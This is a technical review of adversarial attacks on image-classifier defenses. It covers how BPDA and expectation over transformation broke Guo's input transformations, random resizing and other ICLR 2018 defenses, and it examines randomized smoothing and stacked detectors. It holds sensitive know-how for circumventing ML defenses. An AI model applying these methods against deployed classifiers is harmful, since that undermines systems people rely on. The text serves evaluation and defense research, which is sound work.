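A one-pixel image shows why an attack on quilting needs both techniques. Suppose the database holds patches of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and quilting picks at random between the two nearest. If the pixel is 0.49, the classifier receives either 0.2 or 0.5. The attacker wants to raise the loss, whose slope is −1 at 0.2 and +3 at 0.5. The true derivative is zero under both draws, but passing the gradient straight through quilting gives −1 or +3. An attacker who used a single draw would darken the pixel half the time. The average over both draws is +1, so the attacker brightens it. A step of 0.02 takes the pixel to 0.51, where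 the two nearest patches are 0.5 and 0.8, and the average value reaching the classifier rises from 0.35 to 0.65.

Averaging removes the error from the random draws, but not the error from treating the reconstruction as the identity when computing gradients. For example, suppose total variation minimization keeps each pixel in a strip of four nearly equal gray pixels with probability one half, then rebuilds the strip as a flat patch at the average of the kept pixels. If the classifier's slopes for the four rebuilt pixels are 3, −1, 1 and −1, the true average gradient is about 0.47 for every original pixel, because only the strip's overall brightness survives. The attack uses 3, −1, 1 and −1 however many masks it averages over. A short step in that direction still raises the loss, but only by 29% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. Much of the allowed perturbation goes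 into differences between pixels that the solver smooths away, so the attack works only if the rest is enough to fool the classifier.

### It was enough

Athalye and colleagues attacked a standard Inception-v3, which classifies 78.0% of clean ImageNet images correctly, with the preprocessor in front of it. They used 1,000 random images, each with a random target label. With the strongest defense, accuracy fell to 0% at a normalized dissimilarity of 0.01, the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered and a sixth of the 0.06 in their main tables. According to Athalye and colleagues, the best defenses had kept a ResNet-50 more than 60% accurate at that budget against the strongest attack Guo and colleagues tried. Athalye and colleagues report similar results for Inception-v3 before they used their own attack.

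For random resizing and padding, they also ran the defended classifier ten times per image and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong every time. They don't report this stricter count for the reconstruction defenses. But if 0% means no correct classifications in 1,000 single runs, the average chance that a new mask or choice of patches would lead to a correct classification was probably below about 0.3%.

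Athalye and colleagues describe their networks as standard models and don't mention retraining one on rebuilt images, which had given Guo and colleagues their best results. Retraining probably wouldn't have saved the defense, because a retrained network still has gradients, and quilting's accuracy had already fallen by about half when Guo and colleagues computed ordinary attacks on the weights of the network under attack. But the experiment didn't measure the accuracy of retrained networks. Athalye and colleagues also broke each transformation separately and didn't test Guo's combination of quilting, total variation minimization and cropping.

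In slides for their conference talk, Athalye and Carlini (2018) addressed whether their results were correct. They said they had first reproduced each defense's original claims against the weaker attacks and had shown their findings to the defenders. They added that they could still be wrong, and that they had made their code public for this reason. The paper thanks Laurens van der Maaten, one of Guo's co-authors, and Cihang Xie for discussing their defenses.

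### How large was the perturbation?

The published paper gives the RMS perturbation as 0.05 in its text but 0.005 in its results table, and only the table's figure fits a normalized dissimilarity of 0.01. An RMS perturbation of 0.05 would be a normalized dissimilarity of about 0.1, which is larger than the 0.06 to 0.08 that Guo and colleagues used in their most severe tests. Breaking a defense with a perturbation that large would be much weaker evidence against it.

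An example from Guo and colleagues allows a separate check of the conversion. They state that an I-FGSM perturbation of 0.03 per value had a normalized dissimilarity of 0.075. If every value changed by the full 0.03, their photograph had an RMS value of 0.4, so a dissimilarity of 0.01 would correspond to an RMS perturbation of 0.004.

The text could be wrong about the 0.01 instead, but it also says that the attack used the smallest budget in Guo's paper, which fits 0.01 and not 0.1. The table's 0.005 is a typical change of about 1.3 on the 0-to-255 scale, while the same attackers allowed changes of up to 8 against random resizing.

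An early version of the paper has worse problems with its units. Athalye and colleagues report 0.5% accuracy at an RMS perturbation of 0.007, which they convert to a normalized dissimilarity of 0.0003 and describe as three times smaller than Guo's smallest budget. No two of these three descriptions of the perturbation's size agree. An RMS of 0.007 is a dissimilarity of about 0.014, which is above Guo's smallest budget, and a third of that budget would be 0.0033. The early version also describes the attack on total variation minimization and quilting as BPDA alone, with no averaging over draws. If that's accurate, an attacker could reduce the defenses' accuracy to almost zero without accounting for their randomness, but the confusion over the budget makes this result a poor basis for measuring how much averaging strengthened the attack.

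### Did the attack refute what the defenders claimed?

Guo and colleagues measured their 60% and 90% figures against attackers who did not account for the transformation. The attack that combined both techniques did account for it, so its results do not refute those figures.

Guo and colleagues preferred total variation minimization and quilting to simpler transformations because, they argued, a complex, non-differentiable and possibly random preprocessor makes an attack difficult "even when the adversary knows both" the classifier and the preprocessor. They never tested this claim. Athalye and colleagues refuted it by giving the attacker that knowledge. The attack only had to copy the gradient past the preprocessor and average over its randomness.

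Athalye and colleagues misdescribe what Guo and colleagues tested. They write that Guo and colleagues "do not succeed in white-box attacks" and attribute this to the attacker's lack of access to the randomness. But Guo and colleagues did not report any white-box attacks, and the quoted phrase about randomness being "particularly crucial" comes from a sentence about gray-box results. Guo and colleagues are partly responsible for the confusion, because one sentence in their section on gray-box attacks calls the setting white-box. However, they also state plainly that their comparison with adversarial training assumes an attacker who doesn't know the transformation, and they list attacks designed around the defenses as future work.

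Athalye and colleagues say that they evaluated every defense under the threat model in which it claimed to be secure, and they left out one ICLR paper because it argued only for black-box security. By that rule, the argument in Guo's paper qualifies it for the study, but its experiments alone would not, because they assumed a weaker attacker. Including it seems right, because a reader deciding whether to use quilting would have relied on the argument, but it would have been fairer to mention the weaker attacker in the original experiments.

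According to a footnote based on correspondence with the defenders, the defense may be stronger if the attacker lacks complete information about "the exact quilting process used". The attack runs the real quilting step on every pass, so an attacker without the patch database would have to build a substitute. The defender could keep the database secret without violating Kerckhoffs's principle, which allows a secret key, because a random selection of a million patches could serve as the key. This secrecy would help only if perturbations made with one database usually failed with another.

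Athalye and colleagues think that in a reasonable threat model, the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the system. Guo's gray-box attacker knows the weights, which is more than this minimum requires, but can't query the defended system and doesn't know about the transformation, even when the defender trained the network on transformed images.

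The defenders could also point to the computing time an attack needs, because the attacker has to run a slow preprocessor $m$ times at every step, while the defender may run it only once per prediction. In the early version of their paper, Athalye and colleagues allow that running time might count as security if the attacker's work grew exponentially faster than the defender's. Here it grows only in proportion, so if each reconstruction takes twice as long, the attack does too.

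### Could the original tests have revealed the problem?

Athalye and colleagues list four signs that a defense is hiding gradients instead of removing adversarial examples.

| Warning sign | Guo and colleagues' tests | Xie and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack does better than many-step attacks | Yes for total variation minimization, no for quilting | Yes, but with unequal budgets |
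| Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks | No white-box test | No black-box test |
| Attacks with unlimited distortion fail on some images | No test | Yes, with reservations |
| Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | No test | No test |

When a one-step attack beats many-step attacks, the many-step searches have probably got stuck. Xie and colleagues' tests showed this pattern, but their attacks had unequal budgets, so it is only suggestive. Guo and colleagues' comparison is better matched, because all their attacks had the same average dissimilarity of 0.06, and total variation minimization did worst against the one-step FGSM. But those attacks were computed on the network without the preprocessor, and their searches succeeded there, so the results show which perturbations survived reconstruction, not which searches got stuck.

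Unlimited distortion is a more revealing test for Xie's defense. An attacker who can change an image without limit can turn it into a picture of something else, so if the attack fails, the attack is at fault. Neither Carlini-Wagner nor DeepFool has a fixed distortion budget, yet Inception-v3 kept 62.9% and 81.3% accuracy against them, respectively, even when the attacker used 21 patterns. Both attacks stop, or stop increasing the perturbation, once they fool the network on those patterns, so they could have distorted the images further but were not designed to. That still points to a fault in the attacks, which should have prompted a stronger one before anyone credited the defense.

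Random search would probably have been of little use to the defenders. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit. Finding an adversarial example this way would be informative, but a search could easily find none even where they are plentiful, because random changes to an image with 268,203 values mostly cancel out.

The results reported for thermometer encoding contained a clear warning. Its designers reported that a version with adversarial training had 80% accuracy against their own white-box attack but 67% against adversarial examples transferred from another network. An attacker with full knowledge can also use the transferred examples, so the white-box attack had to be faulty. Guo's and Xie's results contained no warning as clear. For total variation minimization and quilting, the better clue was the design itself, which Guo and colleagues had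 promoted as non-differentiable without having an attack that tried to get around the non-differentiability.

### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues attacked image reconstruction as part of a study of the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They left out two papers with provable guarantees and the one that claimed only black-box security. The table gives accuracy under their attacks, except for the two forms of adversarial training at the bottom, where they couldn't do substantially better than the original evaluations. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

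| Defense | What it does | Images and limit | Accuracy | Obfuscated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each color value into zeros and ones | CIFAR-10, 0.031 L-infinity | 0% | Yes |
| Input transformations (Guo) | Rebuilds or alters the image | ImageNet, 0.005 RMS | 0% | Yes |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | CIFAR-10, 0.031 L-infinity | 0% | Yes |
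| Random resizing and padding (Xie) | Changes size and position | ImageNet, 0.031 L-infinity | 0% | Yes |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by their distances to others inside the network | CIFAR-10, 0.031 L-infinity | 5% | Yes |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward a more probable one | CIFAR-10, 0.031 L-infinity | 9% | Yes |
| Defense-GAN | Substitutes the closest image a generative model can make | MNIST, 0.005 RMS | 55% | Yes |
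| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on examples made against an earlier network | CIFAR-10, 0.015 L-infinity | 15% | No |
| Adversarial training | Trains on examples made with many-step attacks | CIFAR-10, 0.031 L-infinity | 47% | No |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of those as completely broken, including PixelDefend, which kept 9% accuracy under attack, and Defense-GAN as partly broken. Local intrinsic dimensionality was proposed as a way to study and detect adversarial examples, not as a full defense, so counting it among the six is a little harsh. It was broken without any gradient through the detector, using adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, which the detector accepted as normal images.

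The attackers had to revise their result for Defense-GAN. The early version of their paper covered eight defenses, and in it they claimed to have circumvented all seven that obfuscated gradients. For Defense-GAN, they had found adversarial digits that the generative model could itself produce, so a perfect search for the closest image the model can produce would return those digits unchanged. The real defense searches by gradient descent, which is imperfect and does not find them. The published version therefore reports a different attack, using BPDA, that succeeded on only 45% of images.

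Of the two defenses without obfuscated gradients, ordinary adversarial training was more than 70% accurate at a limit of 0.015, while cascade adversarial training was only 15% accurate. The designers of cascade adversarial training had already reported a similar figure, 16%, because they had tested it with a strong many-step attack.

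## Did the randomness ever protect anything?

Athalye and colleagues treated averaging over random draws as necessary for attacking a random defense. Gao and colleagues tested this with the official code for five attacks that used EOT, three by Athalye and colleagues and two by Tramèr and colleagues. They set the number of draws per step to one, so that each step followed the gradient from the latest draw alone. Otherwise they changed only settings such as the number of steps and the step size.

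| Defense | Gradient computations with averaging | Attack success | Gradient computations without averaging | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo's input transformations | 1,000 steps × 30 draws = 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 = 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all (keeps only the strongest activations) | 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
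| A statistical test for adversarial images | 100 × 40 = 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Random resizing and padding did worst. At 100 gradient computations per second, an attack that draws one new pattern at each step takes two seconds per image, down from five minutes. In 200 steps it can use at most 200 of the 12,528 patterns, or 1.6%, yet it fooled the network on every image. Xie and colleagues had earlier computed Carlini-Wagner perturbations through one fixed pattern, and Inception-v3 stayed 97.4% accurate. The two attacks differ in other ways, but drawing a new pattern at each step seems to have mattered much more than averaging over 30 of them.

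The table has only one row for Guo's defense, so it doesn't give separate results for total variation minimization, quilting and cropping. Gao and colleagues ran untargeted attacks, while Athalye and colleagues ran targeted ones, so the ablation doesn't show that the original targeted attacks would have worked as well without averaging.

Averaging did help in the last row of the table, where both attacks used 4,000 gradient computations and the one with averaging succeeded more often. ME-Net, a close relative of total variation minimization, isn't in the table. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked it, averaging over masks more than halved its accuracy, so it may be an exception.

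### Small steps do the averaging

An attack that uses one draw per step still averages the draws, but across its steps. In the earlier example, a pixel's slope is +3 under half of the defense's draws and −1 under the other half. One attacker averages the slopes from 30 draws and moves the pixel by 0.03 times the result. Another takes 30 steps, each time moving the pixel by 0.001 times the slope from a single draw. Both add up 30 slopes and multiply the sum by 0.001, so in either case the pixel rises by 0.03 on average, with a typical error of about 0.011.

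The two attacks are equivalent only if the image hardly changes during those 30 steps, because otherwise the gradients change too. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend more steps and a smaller step size. Against Guo's defense, they cut the step size by a factor of 100. Against random resizing, they kept the step size the same and still succeeded with a fifth of the steps, so the gradients from different patterns must have been similar enough to need little averaging.

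Attacks that keep only the sign of each slope, as the L-infinity form of PGD does, give every random draw equal weight, whatever the size of its slope. With a single draw per step, such an attack works when most draws agree on the direction.

### Where averaging within a step still helps

Gao and colleagues say their ablation doesn't invalidate EOT as a way to strengthen evaluations. To find out when EOT helps, they compared attacks on defenses with different amounts of randomness, keeping the total number of gradient computations the same.

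One of these defenses rotates the image by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees. On 1,000 ImageNet images, with a limit of 8/255 and 50 gradient computations per image, an attack with 10 steps of five random draws and an attack with 50 steps of one draw both succeeded 100% of the time when any wrong label counted and 99.0% of the time when targeted at a chosen label. Against a defense that adds a randomly chosen type of noise, targeted attacks succeeded on nearly every image with either 10 steps of 10 draws or 100 steps of one.

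The result changed when Gao and colleagues added heavy Gaussian noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. With 1,000 gradient computations, an attack that averaged gradients over 10 random draws at each of 100 steps produced the target label for 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for an attack that took 1,000 steps with one draw each. At half that noise level, the attack without averaging did well if it ran for long enough. The researchers say targeted attacks benefit more from averaging because they have a stricter objective and need more precise gradients.

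*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a random defense based on filtering the image, also found that more draws made the attack stronger. Raising the number of draws per step from 5 to 20 lowered measured accuracy by 5.82 percentage points at a limit of 1/255 and by about 19 points at limits of 4/255 to 8/255. But the attack with 20 draws used four times as much computation, and spending that computation on extra steps might have worked equally well.

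Gao and colleagues suggest that anyone evaluating a new defense tune the ordinary attacks before trying more elaborate ones. If the only successful attack on record is elaborate, readers may assume that the defense stops simpler attacks, which was not true of random resizing.

### Learning to ignore the defense

A defender might respond by adding more randomness. The network would then make more mistakes on ordinary images, so the defender would usually retrain it on images that have gone through the same random preprocessor. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining removes the protection. Write $t_\theta$ for the preprocessor with random choices $\theta$ and $F$ for the classifier's predicted label. The classifier is invariant to the defense if

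$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and every } x$$

If $F$ is exactly invariant to the preprocessor's random draws, an attacker can ignore the preprocessor, because any image that fools $F$ by itself also fools $F$ after every possible draw. Real networks are only approximately invariant, and a defender would like them to be invariant on clean images and unstable on adversarial ones. Gao and colleagues identify this as one possible solution, but it isn't clear that retraining produces it.

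"On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses" proves a trade-off in a model where each "image" is one number $x$. In each class, $x$ is normally distributed with a variance of 1 and a mean equal to the class label, +1 or −1. The undefended classifier predicts the sign of $x$, and the attacker can shift $x$ by up to $\epsilon$ toward the wrong class.

The defense adds random noise with a mean of 1 and a variance of $\sigma^2$, which scatters the points and shifts them to the right. The classifier still splits them at zero, so it gets half of class −1 wrong even without an attack. Retraining moves the dividing line to 1, which corrects for the shift but not the scatter. The defender then classifies each point many times with fresh noise and takes a majority vote. After the correction, the noise is as likely to move a point left as right, so the vote almost always matches the sign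 of $x$, and the defended classifier gives nearly the same answers as the undefended one.

The percentages below are calculated from Gao and colleagues' formulas for each stage, with $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\sigma^2=1$. For example, the share of all points that the undefended classifier still classifies correctly under attack is $\Phi(1-\epsilon)=\Phi(0.5)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

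| Stage | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack, as a share of all points | Correct under attack, as a share of points first classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as in the last column, where the defense seems to help. It raises the figure from 82.2% to 85.7%, and each move toward invariance removes some of the gain. In the column for all points, however, the noisy classifier gets fewer points right under attack than the undefended one, and accuracy recovers as the classifier becomes more invariant.

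Out of 1,000 points, the attacker overturns 150 correct answers without the defense and 102 with it, but the noise has already reduced the number of correct answers by 131. Many points near the dividing line are vulnerable to the attacker, and those that the noise gets wrong first are no longer counted. In this model the gain comes from excluding those points, and the defender would have done better to leave the classifier alone. Gao and colleagues recognize that this is an odd kind of robustness, since they attribute it to errors that the defense introduces.

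The last stage also depends on the classifier being linear. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that taking the most common prediction under Gaussian noise never changes the predictions of a two-class linear classifier. A neural network isn't linear, so a vote over noisy copies of an image can produce a different classifier, possibly a more robust one.

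### The trade-off in photographs

To test the trade-off on real networks, Gao and colleagues used ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and a ResNet-34 that classified 96.9% of its images correctly. They measured each defense before and after training the network further on images processed by that defense, and took a majority vote over 500 predictions. The attacker had full knowledge of the defense and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

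In one experiment, the preprocessor combined up to six random transformations from a larger collection called BaRT. Further training brought accuracy on clean images above 90%, but it also gradually raised the attacker's success rate to nearly 100%.

Another preprocessing defense added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5. Before further training, a targeted attack hardly ever worked when the standard deviation was 0.3 or more. After the training, the attack worked much more often, but this defense kept more of its protection than the transformations did.

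Gao and colleagues again left out images that the network had misclassified before an untargeted attack. That matters less here than in the one-dimensional model. If an untargeted attack succeeds on nearly every image that the network first classified correctly, accuracy under attack is close to zero whether or not the misclassified images are counted. The transformations therefore hindered the attacker before retraining, but hardly at all afterward. The experiment can't show whether the network really had fewer adversarial examples before retraining or only gave the attacker noisier gradients.

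Guo and colleagues' large gains from retraining don't contradict this. Their attacker computed perturbations on the old network, while Gao's attacked the retrained one through the preprocessor. Retraining can help against perturbations made for another network and still weaken the defense against an attacker who knows about it. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues report no evidence that such defenses work in the white-box setting, except for randomized smoothing, which can certify robustness that a classifier already has.

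### Extra work for the attacker

The best argument for unpredictability is that it makes attacks take more effort. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018), Sharad, Truong and colleagues attacked three randomized defenses on 100 ImageNet images with random target labels. They used EOT against Guo's random cropping, BPDA against a defense that adds uniform noise to every pixel, and both against their own defense, which adds the same noise and then rounds the colors. They didn't test total variation minimization or quilting.

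Attacks broke all three defenses, but they took more steps when the defense was random. Without randomness, an attack raised the target label's probability to 0.8 in fewer than 20 steps, whereas 20 steps against the random defenses raised it to 0.6 at most. Reaching 0.6 took 20 to 50 steps against cropping, depending on crop size. Against noise followed by rounding, it took 45 steps when the noise ranged up to 0.1 in either direction and 140 when it ranged up to 0.2.

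Sharad and colleagues call this "moderately harder" and suggest that it could be enough where an attacker has little time. That seems optimistic based on the step counts alone, since Athalye and colleagues routinely ran 1,000 steps. The size of the perturbations is better evidence. Attacks on the deterministic defenses produced confident misclassifications with a normalized L2 dissimilarity below 0.02, while attacks on the two noise defenses needed more than 0.025 at the lower noise level and more than 0.035 at the higher one. This could mean that no smaller perturbation would have worked, in which case the noise made the classifier somewhat more robust, or that noisy gradients made the attack less efficient at finding small perturbations.

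The noise lowered accuracy on clean images, from 69.4% with 5-bit color alone to 63.0% with 5-bit color and noise of up to 0.1.

### Noise with a proof

Randomized smoothing uses randomness in a way that doesn't depend on surprising anyone. The defender takes any classifier $f$, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and predicts the label that $f$ gives most often:

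$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\left(f(x+\eta)=c\right),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose $f$ gives the correct label with probability $p_A$ under this noise and the next most common label with probability $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

in L2 distance can change the prediction of $g$. With two classes this simplifies to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 90% of noisy copies get the right label, $R$ is 0.64.

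The proof bounds the worst case. The noisy copies of the original image form a cloud, and the attacker moves its center by $\delta$. Of all classifiers that are right on a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, the one that does worst on the shifted cloud has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Its probability of being right falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 lowers this probability from 90% to 61% at worst, so the majority vote still gives the correct label. The worst-case probability reaches 50% at a length of 0.64.

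The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the network, the noise distribution and the defender's algorithm, because $g$ is a fixed function defined by an average. The defender can only estimate this average from many noisy copies, but can make the chance of a false guarantee as small as desired.

On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 49% against perturbations of length 0.5, with 67% accuracy on clean images. At length 2.0, the guarantee covered 19% of images and clean accuracy was 57%. The attack that reduced accuracy under Guo's defenses to 0% was allowed an RMS change of 0.005, which is a length of about 1.9 on a 224 by 224 image. Changing every value in an image of that size by 0.031, as in the attack on random resizing, gives a length of 12, four times the largest radius for which Cohen and colleagues list a result. Sharad and colleagues also mention later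 work by Ghiasi and others, who made changes that exceed the certified length but are invisible to people, so the certificate doesn't cover everything a defender might care about.

### Why the proof doesn't cover reconstruction or resizing

The proof works because the noisy versions of the original image overlap with those of the attacker's image. A noisy picture could have come from either, so no classifier can treat the two sets completely differently. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states the general form of such a guarantee, which depends on a distance between the two distributions of randomized inputs. When the distributions barely overlap, the proof gives no useful guarantee.

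Random resizing and padding turns an image into one of 12,528 possible versions. A clean image and an adversarial image almost never share a version, so a network can classify every version of the clean image correctly and every version of the adversarial image incorrectly. Athalye and colleagues found something close to this.

Total variation minimization does create some overlap, because two images give the same reconstruction if the mask drops every value in which they differ. If they differ in only one value, this happens with probability one half. A network that is right on every reconstruction of the clean image could therefore be wrong on half of the reconstructions of the altered one, so a correct majority isn't guaranteed. When the attacker changes thousands of values, the overlap is essentially zero.

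With quilting, a small enough change to the image may leave every list of candidate patches the same, and then it has no effect. If a change replaces one of the ten candidates at each of $k$ positions, the chance that quilting picks none of the new patches is $0.9^k$. This falls below one half at $k=7$, and a 224 by 224 image has 5,329 positions. An image close to a point where the candidate lists switch can lose candidates after a very small change, so there is no fixed distance within which all images are safe.

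Taking a vote over many reconstructions doesn't fix this, since the same perturbation can change all the votes. A defender could instead add Gaussian noise before running total variation minimization. Cohen and colleagues' theorem places no conditions on the base classifier $f$, so it would cover this combination. The guarantee would come from the noise, and the reconstruction would help only if it made noisy images easier for the network to recognize. Tramèr and colleagues write that defenses without a principled use of randomness "rarely benefit from its addition".

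### Should the attacker know the draw?

Under the 2018 rules, the attacker doesn't know which random draw the defense will make. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) argues that tests under this rule can overstate robustness. The paper studies defenses that add noise to an image and then remove it with a diffusion model, which is trained to turn noise into pictures step by step.

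One argument that randomness helps is that the attacker computes gradients with one set of random draws and the defense then classifies the image with another. Each set of draws gives a different function, so on this view the attack is a transfer attack, like using a perturbation made for one network against another. Expectation over transformation (EOT) optimizes the perturbation against the average of these functions, but the defense classifies the image with only one.

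They measured how far apart the attacks were. Two perturbations made for the same image under different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.08, where 1 would mean the same direction. Perturbations from EOT had a correlation of 0.17 with those made for one particular seed. Yuezhang and Wei then gave the attacker the seed that the defense would use:

| Test | Ordinary attack, random seed | With EOT, random seed | Attack with the seed known |
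|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | 71.9% accuracy | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, limit 4/255 | 63.7% accuracy | 59.0% | 29.5% |

Researchers who studied a diffusion-based defense concluded that most of its apparent robustness came from randomness misleading the attacker, and that the rest came from the diffusion model shrinking the differences between nearby images.

Whether 59.3% is an overstatement depends on what the defender can keep secret. If the defense draws its noise after the attacker has submitted the image, the attacker can't tailor a perturbation to that exact draw. The best option is a perturbation that works well on average, which EOT tries to find, and 23.7% is the accuracy against a stronger attacker than the defense would face. But EOT may not have found the best average perturbation either. Yuezhang and Wei expect accuracy to fall if the attacker averages over many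 more draws, and they cite other evaluations of diffusion defenses in which accuracy was about 46% on CIFAR-10.

The dispute doesn't change the finding that random resizing and Guo's transformations failed. Attackers using EOT had already reduced accuracy under both defenses to 0% without knowing the random draw, so knowing it could not have reduced accuracy further.

In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) judge a defense by its average prediction over many random draws instead of fixing the draw. *Stochastic Security* had recommended this averaging. It had found that with only about ten draws, some images changed label from one run to the next, although the average over 150 draws was consistently right.

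Du and colleagues also computed exact gradients through the whole defense, storing the image at each stage and recomputing the rest as needed to save memory. Against one diffusion defense on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, averaging 50 draws per prediction instead of using one raised clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33% but lowered accuracy under their attack from 45.69% to 42.75%. This matches the direction of Gao's trade-off, and here it holds when accuracy is measured over all images.

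The quality of the gradient mattered more than the number of draws. *Stochastic Security* had reported that a defense purifying images with an energy-based model kept 54.9% accuracy against an attack using EOT and the identity approximation. Du and colleagues, including Mitch Hill, who also worked on that paper, used exact gradients to attack a defense of the same general kind. They reduced its accuracy to 6.08%, even though it averaged its predictions over 50 random draws.

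## Does stacking obstacles make a defense stronger?

If one obstacle stops some attacks and another stops others, a defense with both should stop more attacks than either alone. Suppose rounding an image's colors defeats 70% of a collection of adversarial images, and smoothing the image also defeats 70%. If the two fail independently, only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, will get past both.

The arithmetic is correct for images made in advance. But an attacker who knows about the defense searches all the images within the limit and needs only one that works. The 9% is the share of old perturbations that survive both obstacles, so the defender can't use it to judge whether an attacker could build a new one that does.

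The result also depends on how the defender connects the components. If a system rejects an image whenever any of several detectors flags it, the attacker needs an image that gets past all of them. The smallest successful perturbation can't be smaller than the one needed against the hardest detector alone, but it may not be much larger if the images that fool one detector tend to fool the others. Running preprocessors one after another doesn't provide this guarantee, because a later step can enlarge a change that an earlier one let through, as rounding sometimes does.

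### One loop for any number of layers

Suppose the defender runs $k$ preprocessing steps in a row, some of them random and some without a usable derivative. The attacker runs the whole stack $m$ times and computes

$$\hat{g}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} J_1^{\top}J_2^{\top}\cdots J_k^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(z,y)\Big|_{z=z_j}$$

where $z_j$ is the image that reaches the classifier on run $j$. For each differentiable step, $J_i$ is the true Jacobian for that run. For every other step, it is the Jacobian of a smooth substitute, as in BPDA. Adding another layer adds one factor to the product and a little computing time. The classifier at the end hasn't changed, so the same small changes to $z$ still mislead it.

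Extra layers can still make the gradient estimate worse. Suppose each substitute, used alone, gives a direction that raises the loss 80% as fast as the true gradient, and the errors in different layers are unrelated. With ten such layers, the loss rises only about 11% as fast ($0.8^{10}$). An attack can still succeed at that speed, but probably not within a short test. Xiao and Zheng blamed errors of this kind when BPDA stopped working against their many-step preprocessor.

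### Three combinations from 2017

He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether several weak defenses combine into a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of each and measured the L2 distance the attack needed.

Feature squeezing, the first combination, classifies an image three times: unchanged, with its colors rounded to fewer levels, and smoothed by a median filter. It flags the image if the three predictions differ too much. Its designers argued that rounding removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few, so each removes changes the other misses. They reported 99.74% accuracy at telling clean images from adversarial ones when attackers didn't know about the detector.

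Another combination, called specialists+1, adds specialist networks to a general classifier. Each specialist can assign only some of the labels, and disagreement among the networks lowers the system's confidence. He and colleagues built the last combination themselves from three detectors that different groups had designed separately, and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it.

The attack on all three detectors at once adds "flagged" to the classifier as one more label. This label's score exceeds all the others whenever any detector flags the input. An ordinary targeted attack on the enlarged classifier, aimed at any of the original labels, succeeds only if it evades every detector.

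| Combination | Images | L2 distance with no defense | With color rounding alone | With the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | | 0.18 |

Against feature squeezing and the specialists, the attacks succeeded on every image. On MNIST, combining the two kinds of squeezing forced the attacker to distort images 23% more than rounding alone did. He et al. call the resulting distortions very small, which understates them. A distance of 4.76 over 784 pixels is an RMS change of 0.17 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. But most of the increase over an undefended model came from rounding every pixel to pure black or white, which suits handwritten digits and few other pictures.

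On CIFAR-10, the combination took less distortion to fool than one of its parts. This is surprising because an image that gets past the combined detector must produce similar predictions with and without rounding, so it should usually fool the classifier after rounding as well. The most likely explanation is that 0.945 was too high. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attackers searched on the network without it and kept any images that happened to work once rounded. A better search would probably have found smaller perturbations.

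The specialists seem to have raised the required distance by 81%. However, He and colleagues' attacks in this test had to produce a particular wrong label, while their baseline of 1.38 seems to come from attacks that could produce any wrong label. The average distance was 1.86 for 33 images whose target was a label the network often confused with the correct one.

For the three detectors, He and colleagues also measured how often an image made to evade one detector evaded another. Images made against the detector by Metzen and colleagues fooled the one by Feinman and colleagues 92% of the time and the one by Gong and colleagues 51% of the time. Images made against Feinman's detector fooled the other two only 21% and 18% of the time, so the detectors weren't redundant. Even so, evading all three took a distance of only 0.18, close to what the strongest single detector required.

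### Pixel Deflection

Prakash and colleagues' Pixel Deflection combines the same two obstacles as Guo's defenses. It randomly replaces pixels with near neighbors, and this step has no useful derivative. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini attacked it on ImageNet with projected gradient descent, using BPDA for the replacement step. They limited the change to 4/255, half the limit used against random resizing and padding.

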